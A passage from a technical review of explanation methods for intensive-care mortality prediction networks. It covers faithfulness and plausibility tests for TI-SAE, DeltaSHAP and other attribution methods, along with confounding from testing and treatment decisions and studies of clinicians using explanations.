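One learned pattern combines rising urea and creatinine with falling urine output. Patients in whom it was active had odds of death about five times as high as other patients. Other patterns are less clear, such as one for severe acidosis that includes a type of insulin, which may only mean that diabetic patients often have both.

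The dictionary describes what the model represents, which may include information that the model never uses to predict death. A small additional network, the selector, therefore chooses the windows that matter for each prediction. Training rewards the selector when the chosen windows alone reproduce the model's output, and when leaving them out moves the output away from the predicted class. These goals closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although the selector works on internal representations and the tests alter the patient's data. The selector accounts for much of TI-SAE's performance. When Yeo and colleagues ranked windows by their activity instead, the average faithfulness score for the main transformer fell from 0.086 to 0.037.

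### Three ways to remove a measurement

To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues remove between 5% and 50% of each patient's measurements, starting with the highest-ranked, and average comprehensiveness over these fractions. They remove measurements in three ways:

- deleting the event from the list
- replacing its value with the variable's median in the training data
- replacing its value with the patient's nearest real measurement of the same variable.

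They prefer the nearest measurement as the replacement because it keeps the record most realistic, which should reduce the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. With this replacement, the main transformer's scores for MIMIC-III mortality were 0.149 for TI-SAE, 0.100 for attention weights, 0.086 for Integrated Gradients, 0.028 for Dynamask and 0.001 for a random ranking. The TI-SAE score means that removing its top measurements lowered the probability of the predicted class by about 15 percentage points on average. The probability fell by 20.0 points with 30% of measurements removed but by only 14.6 points with 50% removed, so removing the additional 20% moved predictions back towards the original class.

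The next table shows the leading method for each model and replacement, based on scores averaged over the three tasks and both databases. Where another method led, TI-SAE's score follows in brackets. TSR, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2020, rescales gradient scores by the importance of each time step.

| Model | Nearest measurement | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformer | TI-SAE 0.086 | TI-SAE 0.197 | Integrated Gradients 0.100 (0.092) |
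| Main transformer with pretraining | TI-SAE 0.076 | TI-SAE 0.071 | Integrated Gradients 0.086 (0.071) |
| HyMaTE | TI-SAE 0.097 | Attention 0.143 (0.118) | TI-SAE 0.099 |
| BAT | TI-SAE 0.043 | TSR 0.100 (0.074) | TSR 0.071 (0.038) |
| STraTS | TSR 0.071 (0.016) | Dynamask 0.252 (0.067) | Integrated Gradients 0.106 (0.015) |

The choice of replacement matters here as well. TI-SAE leads for four of the five models when values are replaced with the nearest measurement, for two when they are deleted, and for one when they are replaced with the median, where its lead is only 0.001. Yeo and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients each variable's median as its reference value, so the median test suits that method, just as replacement with zeros did in the TIMING study.

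Replacing removed values with the nearest measurement may favor TI-SAE for a different reason. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 140 from hour 38 to hour 42 and 90 before that. Removing only the reading at hour 40 replaces it with another 140, so the input doesn't change. If the replacement must come from a measurement that stays in the record, removing the whole run replaces it with 90. An explanation that selects entire stretches of a variable would then change the prediction more than one that selects scattered readings, even if both had found equally important evidence.

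The comparison probably also favors TI-SAE because of how it treats the signs of the scores. TI-SAE's selector looks for evidence that supports the predicted class, but Yeo and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients scores by absolute size, regardless of whether they supported or opposed that class. In the TIMING study, ranking by absolute size hid most of Integrated Gradients' effect on the predicted class. Repeating the comparison with signed scores would show how much of TI-SAE's lead remains.

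On STraTS, TI-SAE did poorly with every replacement. STraTS repeatedly averages its representations, which makes different measurements look alike and therefore hard for the dictionary to separate. When Yeo and colleagues swapped the averaging for a more common design, TI-SAE's score for MIMIC-III mortality rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 for Integrated Gradients.

The study is a weak test of several older methods. FIT and WinIT ran without the generators that normally supply their replacement values. Extrmask did about as badly as a random ranking even after adaptation to event data, so Yeo and colleagues left it out of the comparison. These results provide little evidence of how well the methods explain a GRU that reads a complete hourly table.

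### Organ-failure scores as a stand-in for the truth

To measure plausibility, the study used SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to list the measurements that an explanation ought to rank highly. Doctors use SOFA to rate six organ systems from 0 for normal to 4 for the most severe failure. For example, a creatinine level above 1.2 milligrams per decilitre scores 1, and one above 5.0 scores 4. Mean blood pressure below 70 scores 1, and drugs that raise blood pressure score 2 to 4 depending on the drug and dose.

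Yeo and colleagues give each relevant measurement the score of its organ system at that time and count the measurement as severe if the score is above zero. They calculate the chance that an explanation ranks a randomly chosen severe measurement above a randomly chosen non-severe one. This is also an AUROC, but it compares measurements instead of patients.

For the main transformer on MIMIC-III mortality, TI-SAE scored 0.756, attention 0.616, WinIT 0.601, Integrated Gradients 0.567, and Dynamask 0.507, which is close to chance. TI-SAE also scored highest for the pretrained transformer and HyMaTE, but it scored below TSR for BAT (0.598 vs. 0.649) and below WinIT for STraTS (0.516 vs. 0.644).

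SOFA is a rough substitute for ground truth, even on medical grounds. Under these rules, a creatinine of 1.3 counts the same as one of 6. Lactate isn't part of SOFA, so a dangerously high lactate doesn't count as severe, and an explanation that ranks it first loses points.

Yeo and colleagues describe agreement with SOFA as necessary but not sufficient for clinical plausibility. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because most patients survive and a good explanation of a low risk should often point to normal readings. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with acute liver injury has a predicted risk of death of 1.6%. The TI-SAE explanation gives most weight to the patient's full consciousness, normal platelets and adequate urine output. A doctor might well find this convincing, but the plausibility measure penalises it because all three score zero on SOFA, while the patient's raised bilirubin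 counts as severe.

### When faithfulness and plausibility disagree

Yeo and colleagues removed parts of TI-SAE one at a time to find out which ones matter. These results are for the main transformer on MIMIC-III mortality, with the nearest measurement as the replacement.

| Version | Faithfulness | Agreement with SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| Full TI-SAE | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| Without the preference for one organ system per pattern | 0.184 | 0.734 |
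| Without time windows | 0.145 | 0.777 |
| Without the limit on variables per pattern | 0.061 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder with a modified selector | 0.155 | 0.568 |

The second row is the most informative. Training penalises TI-SAE for patterns that mix organ systems. With this penalty, 91.9% of patterns had at least two variables from the same system, compared with 36.9% without it. The penalty makes patterns much easier for a doctor to recognise, but faithfulness was 0.035 higher without it, a gap several times the standard deviation of 0.006 between training runs of the full method. Apparently the model combines variables in ways that don't follow organ systems, and the penalty hides some of this.

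The ordinary autoencoder was about as faithful as TI-SAE but agreed with SOFA only slightly better than chance. The time windows and organ groups therefore mainly make the explanations more readable, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model works as they describe.

A similar conflict arose when Yeo and colleagues chose which layer of the pretrained transformer to explain. The first of its four layers scored 0.216 for faithfulness on MIMIC-III mortality, and the second scored 0.091. They chose the second because explanations from the first agreed with SOFA little better than chance on several tasks. This may be sensible for a tool that doctors will read, but they gave up more than half of the measured faithfulness to get more plausible explanations.

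Faithfulness and agreement with SOFA can also rank methods in opposite orders. For STraTS on MIMIC-IV mortality, Dynamask had by far the highest faithfulness score, 0.204, but its agreement with SOFA was 0.484, slightly worse than chance. WinIT had the best agreement with SOFA, 0.621, but a faithfulness score of only 0.052. Dynamask had an advantage in the faithfulness test because it fitted its masks to the replacement used there. Even so, choosing between the two by SOFA agreement alone would have favoured WinIT, which changed the predictions much less.

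### What the clinicians rated

Yeo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write a short clinical label, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria", for each commonly used pattern. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, then rated a sample of 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their mean ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no label received a 1.

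The clinicians saw the same information as the language model: the pattern's three main variables, its association with death, and up to ten example patients. Their ratings therefore show that the labels describe the patterns well, but not whether the mortality model used those patterns to predict death. The study also included no labels for random groups of variables as a comparison. This makes a rating of 4 hard to interpret, because a good language model might find a convincing name for many such groups.

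The clinicians agreed only weakly about individual labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of raters scored between 0.11 and 0.47. Some objected to labels that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a pattern whose variables couldn't distinguish between types of shock.

In a second test, the language model wrote a short paragraph explaining each of 50 predictions, once from TI-SAE's top five patterns and once from the top 75 measurements of Integrated Gradients. The same clinicians compared the paragraphs without knowing which method each came from. By majority vote, TI-SAE's paragraph was better at identifying clinical concepts in 39 cases and worse in four. It was more useful for deciding on next steps in 23 cases and less useful in nine. Neither test measured whether the explanations improved clinicians' decisions.

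The clinicians then saw the output of both methods and judged which paragraph represented its source more faithfully. Each method received four votes, and there were 42 ties. These votes measure only whether the language model summarised the output correctly, so a faithful paragraph could still be based on an unfaithful attribution.

Much of TI-SAE's advantage came from the labels. When GPT-4o judged how well the same 50 pairs identified clinical concepts, it preferred TI-SAE by 33 to 15. After Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, the result was 24 to 23. When they let the language model first group the Integrated Gradients measurements into its own concepts, Integrated Gradients won by 39 to 11. The language model also received the patient's full record each time, so it could have written a medically sensible paragraph from almost any list of measurements.

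### How a model can use lactate for the wrong reason

Suppose a network has learned a shortcut from doctors' behaviour. They repeat lactate tests when they are worried about a patient, so the network simply counts the tests:

risk in percent = 10 + 8 × number of lactate tests

The network predicts a 42% risk of death for a patient with four lactate results between 3.0 and 5.2. It would have predicted the same risk if all four results had been normal. An explanation ranks the four lactate measurements first, which any intensive-care doctor would still find plausible.

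The replacements in the TI-SAE study can help detect such a shortcut. Replacing all four results with a normal median leaves the risk at 42%, while deleting the events lowers it to 10%. For the main transformer, deleting TI-SAE's top measurements had about twice the effect of replacing them with medians (0.197 versus 0.092). The transformer may therefore rely partly on which tests and treatments appear in the record, whatever their values. But deletion could also have a larger effect because it removes more information, and the two scores were the same for the pretrained transformer.

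In this example, the explanation at least identifies the right events, but an explanation could get those wrong too. If the network's predictions depended only on how often nurses recorded blood pressure, a method that favours abnormal values would still rank the high lactate first, and a panel of clinicians would probably approve.

### Clinical interpretations in earlier studies

Earlier studies assessed plausibility less formally, by looking at which features an explanation ranked highly and citing medical research that agreed. Jang and colleagues did this for the link that TIMING found between lower blood pressure and survival. In contrast, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) interpreted one MIMIC-III patient's falling blood pressure, fast heart rate and rapid breathing as signs of approaching death. They used *CGS-Mask*, which marks runs of consecutive hours as important.

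SOFA also treats low blood pressure as a sign of organ failure, but TIMING's attribution could still be faithful. The network may have learned to lower its predicted risk when pressure is low, perhaps from patients whose pressure was below average but healthy. If it also did so for patients in shock, that would be a dangerous fault, and a faithful explanation would reveal it. Citing a study that makes the result seem reasonable could lead researchers to overlook that fault.

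Jang and colleagues also noted that a low ratio of urea to creatinine doesn't indicate a risk of death, in line with published research. But the network receives urea and creatinine as separate features, so the scores alone can't show that the network uses the ratio.

Dingle (2023), in *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, asked four domain experts to review feature importances from seven MIMIC-III mortality models. The experts thought the two models Dingle classed as higher-performing weighted features sensibly. They thought the other five gave too little weight to low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Dingle describes no rating scale, measure of agreement or blinding, and without blinding the experts may have known which models performed better. One of the five supposedly weaker models had the second-highest AUROC under one of the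 two decision thresholds.

Dingle also retrained models using only the highest-ranked inputs from a single ranking for all patients. Some of the better models stayed within 0.02 of their original AUROC with 1% to 5% of the inputs. Those inputs carry much of the information needed for the prediction, but the original models may have relied on other inputs, a limitation shared with ROAR.

In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard averaged Extrmask's scores over patients whom the network predicted would die. The most important features were anion gap, bicarbonate, platelets, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate. He cited research linking most of them to death or serious illness, though he noted that studies of the anion gap conflict. Extrmask's scores have no sign, so the list would look just as plausible if the network had learned that low platelets were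 protective.

The list may reflect the preprocessing code more than medicine. The anion gap is calculated from blood levels of sodium, chloride and bicarbonate. When lactate builds up, the anion gap usually rises and bicarbonate falls. Because of the missing comma in tint, Enguehard's network probably never received lactate, and it may have used anion gap and bicarbonate as substitutes. Running Extrmask on networks trained with and without lactate would show whether anion gap and bicarbonate become less important when the network receives lactate.

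## What the mortality task leaves out of clinical practice

An explanation can be completely faithful to a mortality network and still mislead a doctor about the patient. The network learned from records staff made while treating patients, so its predictions depend on their decisions as well as on the illness. Masking can't detect this problem because it compares an explanation only with the network, and it doesn't measure whether doctors make better decisions after seeing the explanation.

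### A test result also records a decision to test

The network that counted lactate tests was an invented example, but real test orders also carry information about patients' health. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used 272 kinds of laboratory test to predict which of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals would be alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having had the test, whatever its result, predicted survival for 233 of the 272. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but 22 tests were associated with better survival, including some that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

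Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. It predicted survival more accurately than the result for 118 of 174 tests. The effect of timing was large for white blood cell counts, for example.

| When doctors ordered the test | Result | Alive three years later |
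|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | High | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they seldom repeat a blood count within a day unless they think something is wrong.

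The hour of a test probably matters less in intensive care, where every patient is already in hospital. Staff also routinely draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for ward rounds, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains. But the frequency of testing is likely to remain informative. The same review describes a daily glucose rhythm in critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

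Imputation hides only some of this information from a mortality network. In the MIMIC-III tables, each laboratory result repeats until the next one arrives, so a change in the value shows that the laboratory ran a new test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also says that imputation hides only some of this information from its own model, which fills gaps with a trained transformer.

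Take a patient with lactate tests in hours 1 and 5. The six hourly values are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 3.2 and 3.2. A network that counts tests could still do so from the changes:

risk in percent = 10 + 8 × number of changes in the lactate row

The original risk is 18%. Masking one cell has these effects:

| Masked cell | Risk with the patient's average, 2.4 | Risk with the previous value |
|---|---|---|
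| Hour 3, an imputed value | 34% | 18% |
| Hour 5, a real test | 26% | 18% |

Masking a cell in which nobody measured anything has the largest effect, because the replacement looks like two extra tests. Masking the real test with the previous value only moves the change to hour 6. Removing the evidence of testing requires replacing both hour 5 and hour 6 with the earlier result, which lowers the risk to 10%.

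A better table would record whether each value was measured, separately from the value itself. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) used a MIMIC-III benchmark that adds a flag for each variable and hour, showing whether staff measured the value or the software filled it in. Researchers could mask the value and the flag separately to see which one the network relied on. The tables of 27 to 32 features in the GRU studies have no such flags.

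Leaving out patients with missing tests, as *What went wrong and when?* does, tends to select for severe illness, because sicker patients are tested more often. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those in a class for severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. The difference is probably smaller within intensive care.

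### When treatment makes a danger look safe

Treatment can make a risk factor look protective. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted pneumonia deaths so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One of the project's systems produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

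The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The rule was still dangerous, as an example with invented figures shows.

| Patient | Risk of death with usual hospital care | Risk of death at home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 20% |
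| Without asthma | 10% | 12% |

A network trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk for a patient with asthma. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the prediction by 5 percentage points, and masking asthma would confirm this by raising the predicted risk to 10%. But a doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs the figures in the last column, which the records can't provide.

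The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct the weight by hand. They could have repaired the neural networks too, but had no good way to find out what similar patterns the networks had learned.

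Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to 14,199 patients from the project:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the probability of death and $g$ turns it into a score. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. Plotting these terms shows exactly what each contributes, without a masking test. The model had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret.

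The curves again showed asthma as protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose urea nobody had measured, presumably because they looked healthy enough not to need the test.

Finding such a term doesn't show what should replace it. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give a patient with asthma a predicted risk of about 10%, half the risk the patient would face at home. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could redraw the curve, but the experts would have to get the right value from outside these records.

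For the MIMIC-III mortality task, the GRU studies' tables contain vital signs and laboratory results but no drugs. One patient may have a systolic pressure of 100 without medication, while another needs a high dose of a drug to maintain the same pressure. The network receives the same number for both. Masking that number can measure how much the network relies on it, but can't show that the second patient's pressure would fall sharply without the drug.

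### Deaths after treatment stops

Many patients die in intensive care after their doctors and families decide to stop life-sustaining treatment. The mortality label counts these deaths the same as deaths despite full treatment. If a network predicts a high risk of death for an old patient, it may have learned that older patients recover less often, or that doctors and families stop treatment sooner when a patient is old. Masking age would change the prediction equally in either case.

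The label in tint also counts patients as survivors if they move to an ordinary ward for comfort care and die there. Enough of these cases could train a network to predict a lower risk of death from some signs of a hopeless prognosis.

The influence of doctors' judgement is easier to detect in their notes. Bakumenko and colleagues trained one model on notes from the first 48 hours and another on hourly measurements. The notes alone gave an AUROC of 0.876, the measurements gave 0.855, and the two together gave 0.891. The phrase "poor prognosis" raised the predicted risk, while "transfer to step-down", a move to a less intensive unit, lowered it. These attributions may well be faithful, but doctors would learn little from them beyond what a colleague had already concluded.

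Predictions could prompt earlier discussions about the goals of care. This might help families, but it could also make the model appear more accurate than it is. If a high predicted risk leads a family to stop treatment, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction, and the next model will be trained on that outcome.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by including only "full code" patients, for whom staff would attempt resuscitation without restrictions. One of the MIMIC cohorts discussed below included only such patients. However, doctors and families may agree to limit treatment after the first 48 hours, and excluding patients because of those later decisions would use information that was unavailable at the time of prediction.

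### One hospital and many different cohorts

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to reconstruct the patient groups for 38 experiments in 28 published studies that predicted death from MIMIC data. In half of the experiments, the reconstructed group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the original study had 10,202 patients and the reconstruction had 21,969.

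Only three of the 28 studies had shared their code. Some of the 28 apparently omitted rules that seemed too obvious to mention. For example, several studies of death within a year of leaving hospital had probably excluded patients who died before leaving, but did not say so. Johnson and colleagues wanted to test whether the published descriptions were sufficient, so they did not ask the original researchers for missing details.

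They also trained two standard models on each reconstructed group. Logistic regression equalled or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. The groups differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the choice of patients and measurements can matter more than the choice of model. The choice of data may also affect explanations, since a network trained on different patients can learn to rely on different features.

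The explanation studies' cohorts are much easier to compare because many of these studies share the FIT code. However, sharing the code also spread the missing comma that removed lactate.

Results obtained with shared code may still not apply at other hospitals. Repeating a test on MIMIC-IV, as the TI-SAE study did, adds newer patients from the same hospital. A network could rely on that hospital's habits of ordering tests or stopping treatment in both databases, and an explanation that correctly identified this would pass both tests.

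### Explaining a risk that changes every hour

In the mortality task, a model makes one forecast, 48 hours after a patient arrives, but doctors also need forecasts at other times. In *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Johnson and Mark trained models on data from a random time in each patient's stay so that doctors could use them throughout. Their gradient boosting model had an AUROC of 0.920.

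When a model forecasts risk repeatedly, the change in risk can matter more than its level. A 40% risk is good news if it was 70% an hour ago, but alarming if it was 10%. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) divides this change among the measurements that arrived in the latest hour. It gives signed scores to these measurements and none to imputed values.

The scores are Shapley values, which average a measurement's effect over the orders in which the measurements could arrive. For example, a patient's predicted risk might be 20% before a new lactate result and blood pressure reading. Lactate alone would raise it to 30%, blood pressure alone to 25%, and both together to 50%.

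| Order of arrival | Lactate's effect | Pressure's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points | 20 points |
| Pressure first | 25 points | 5 points |
| Average | 17.5 points | 12.5 points |

The averages add up to the full rise of 30 points. With many measurements there are too many orders to try them all, so DeltaSHAP samples 25 at random. When a measurement hasn't arrived, it uses the previous value.

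Kim and colleagues tested DeltaSHAP on about 2.5 million hourly predictions from 41,000 MIMIC-III stays. An LSTM predicted whether each patient would deteriorate within 24 hours. Kim and colleagues then replaced up to a quarter of the latest hour's measurements with their previous values, starting with the highest-ranked. The table shows the change in predicted risk, averaged over the successive replacements, and the average change in AUROC.

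| Method | Movement in risk, percentage points | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 0.226 | 0.040 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.140 | 0.040 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.135 | 0.040 |
| FIT | 0.126 | 0.041 |
| WinIT | 0.101 | 0.020 |

DeltaSHAP moved the predictions 62% more than the next-best method, but this extra movement didn't make the network worse at ranking patients. Before rounding, its change in AUROC was slightly smaller than those of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and FIT.

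Much of DeltaSHAP's lead also depends on replacing values the same way in the explanation and the test. When Kim and colleagues calculated DeltaSHAP's scores with zeros instead of previous values, the movement fell to 0.085 points, below all the other methods in the table. Carrying values forward is still sensible, because the network's preprocessing does the same for missing measurements.

The case studies mostly compare high scores with medical knowledge. In one, DeltaSHAP gave a high score to a fall in oxygen saturation from 92% to 60%. Such a fall can be an emergency, but a loose finger sensor can produce the same reading. The explanation would be equally faithful to the model in both cases, and only someone at the bedside could tell which had happened.

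DeltaSHAP covers only the latest hour, so it can miss delayed effects. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* examined explanations of whole records from HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database. The paper's network predicts every five minutes whether a patient will develop circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. A week's record contains 231 features at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 observations. Gradient methods produce a separate table of scores for each prediction, so explaining every prediction in that record would take about 939 million scores, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

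The study compared 14 methods by plotting their scores for two patients. The gradient methods gave nearly all the importance to the current time step, and their scores changed considerably between predictions five minutes apart. The study treats both results as faults, since a patient's condition seldom changes much in five minutes.

As with the mortality GRU, however, the network may really have relied mostly on the latest readings. The plotted predictions also came from times when the patients were already in circulatory failure, while the task covers only patients who are not. The network probably had no training labels for those times, so the unstable scores are weak evidence about its ordinary predictions.

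Some occlusion, ablation and permutation methods wrongly gave importance to readings taken after the prediction, which the network's design prevented it from using. The correct score for those readings was therefore zero, which makes this one of the few checks on real patient data with a known answer.

*Failure Modes* favours learned masks, such as Dynamask and Extrmask, partly because their scores rose before circulatory failure began. But it ran no masking test to check whether the network used the readings that these methods marked. The circulatory-failure label also depends on treatment, because patients meet the definition when their lactate is high and they either have low blood pressure or receive a drug that acts on the heart or blood vessels. The network therefore partly predicts when doctors will start a drug, and an early rise in the scores could reflect signs that usually prompt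 them to do so.

A doctor would also want to know how certain the scores are. Yadav and Subbian's Monte Carlo ExtremalMask, which samples many masks, is a step towards this. But random sampling makes the masks inconsistent, so its training also penalises variation in them. A low reported uncertainty may therefore partly reflect the penalty. Even a genuinely certain score would concern only the network, and a doctor couldn't use it to judge whether the same model would work at another hospital.

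### Whether explanations improve decisions

A direct way to test whether explanations help doctors is to show them to only some doctors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study that did this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

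Clinicians diagnosed more accurately with an ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without AI, by 4.4 percentage points. This gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

This is the best evidence here on clinicians' decisions, although it involved written cases and image explanations. A table of scores for 48 hours of measurements might work better or worse. But the result makes it hard to assume that doctors will notice a faulty prediction just because it comes with an explanation.

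*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a smaller experiment, suggests one reason. It tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors as they made prescribing decisions in a hospital simulation. The doctors looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but did not give the explanations appreciably more attention when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't match how much they looked at them, which is a reason for caution about clinician ratings like those in the TI-SAE study.

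A newer study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, compared clinicians' insulin dosing decisions without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose plus an explanation. Accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians and forty patient records, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

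Explanations can also persuade doctors without being correct. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their view. If that explanation were unfaithful, the doctor might abandon a correct diagnosis for a reason the model had never used.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models thoroughly instead, including on data from other hospitals. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* makes the opposite case for intensive care, where doctors are responsible for decisions and may hesitate to act on a model they don't understand. Their hesitation is a real difficulty,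 but an explanation that makes doctors more confident without helping them recognise errors could make matters worse.

There is a stronger case for using explanations to find faults in models than to support bedside decisions. *Failure Modes* presents them only as tools for developing and debugging models. Developers have time to investigate a strange result, retrain the network and consult doctors before any patient is at risk. The pneumonia project shows how valuable this can be, although a readable rule, rather than an attribution for a neural network, exposed the asthma problem.

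Attributions could have exposed the missing lactate in the FIT code. A faithful explanation would have given lactate no importance, which might have puzzled a developer with some medical knowledge. None of the MIMIC-III studies appears to report finding the fault this way, perhaps because researchers usually inspect the top of a feature ranking and not the bottom.
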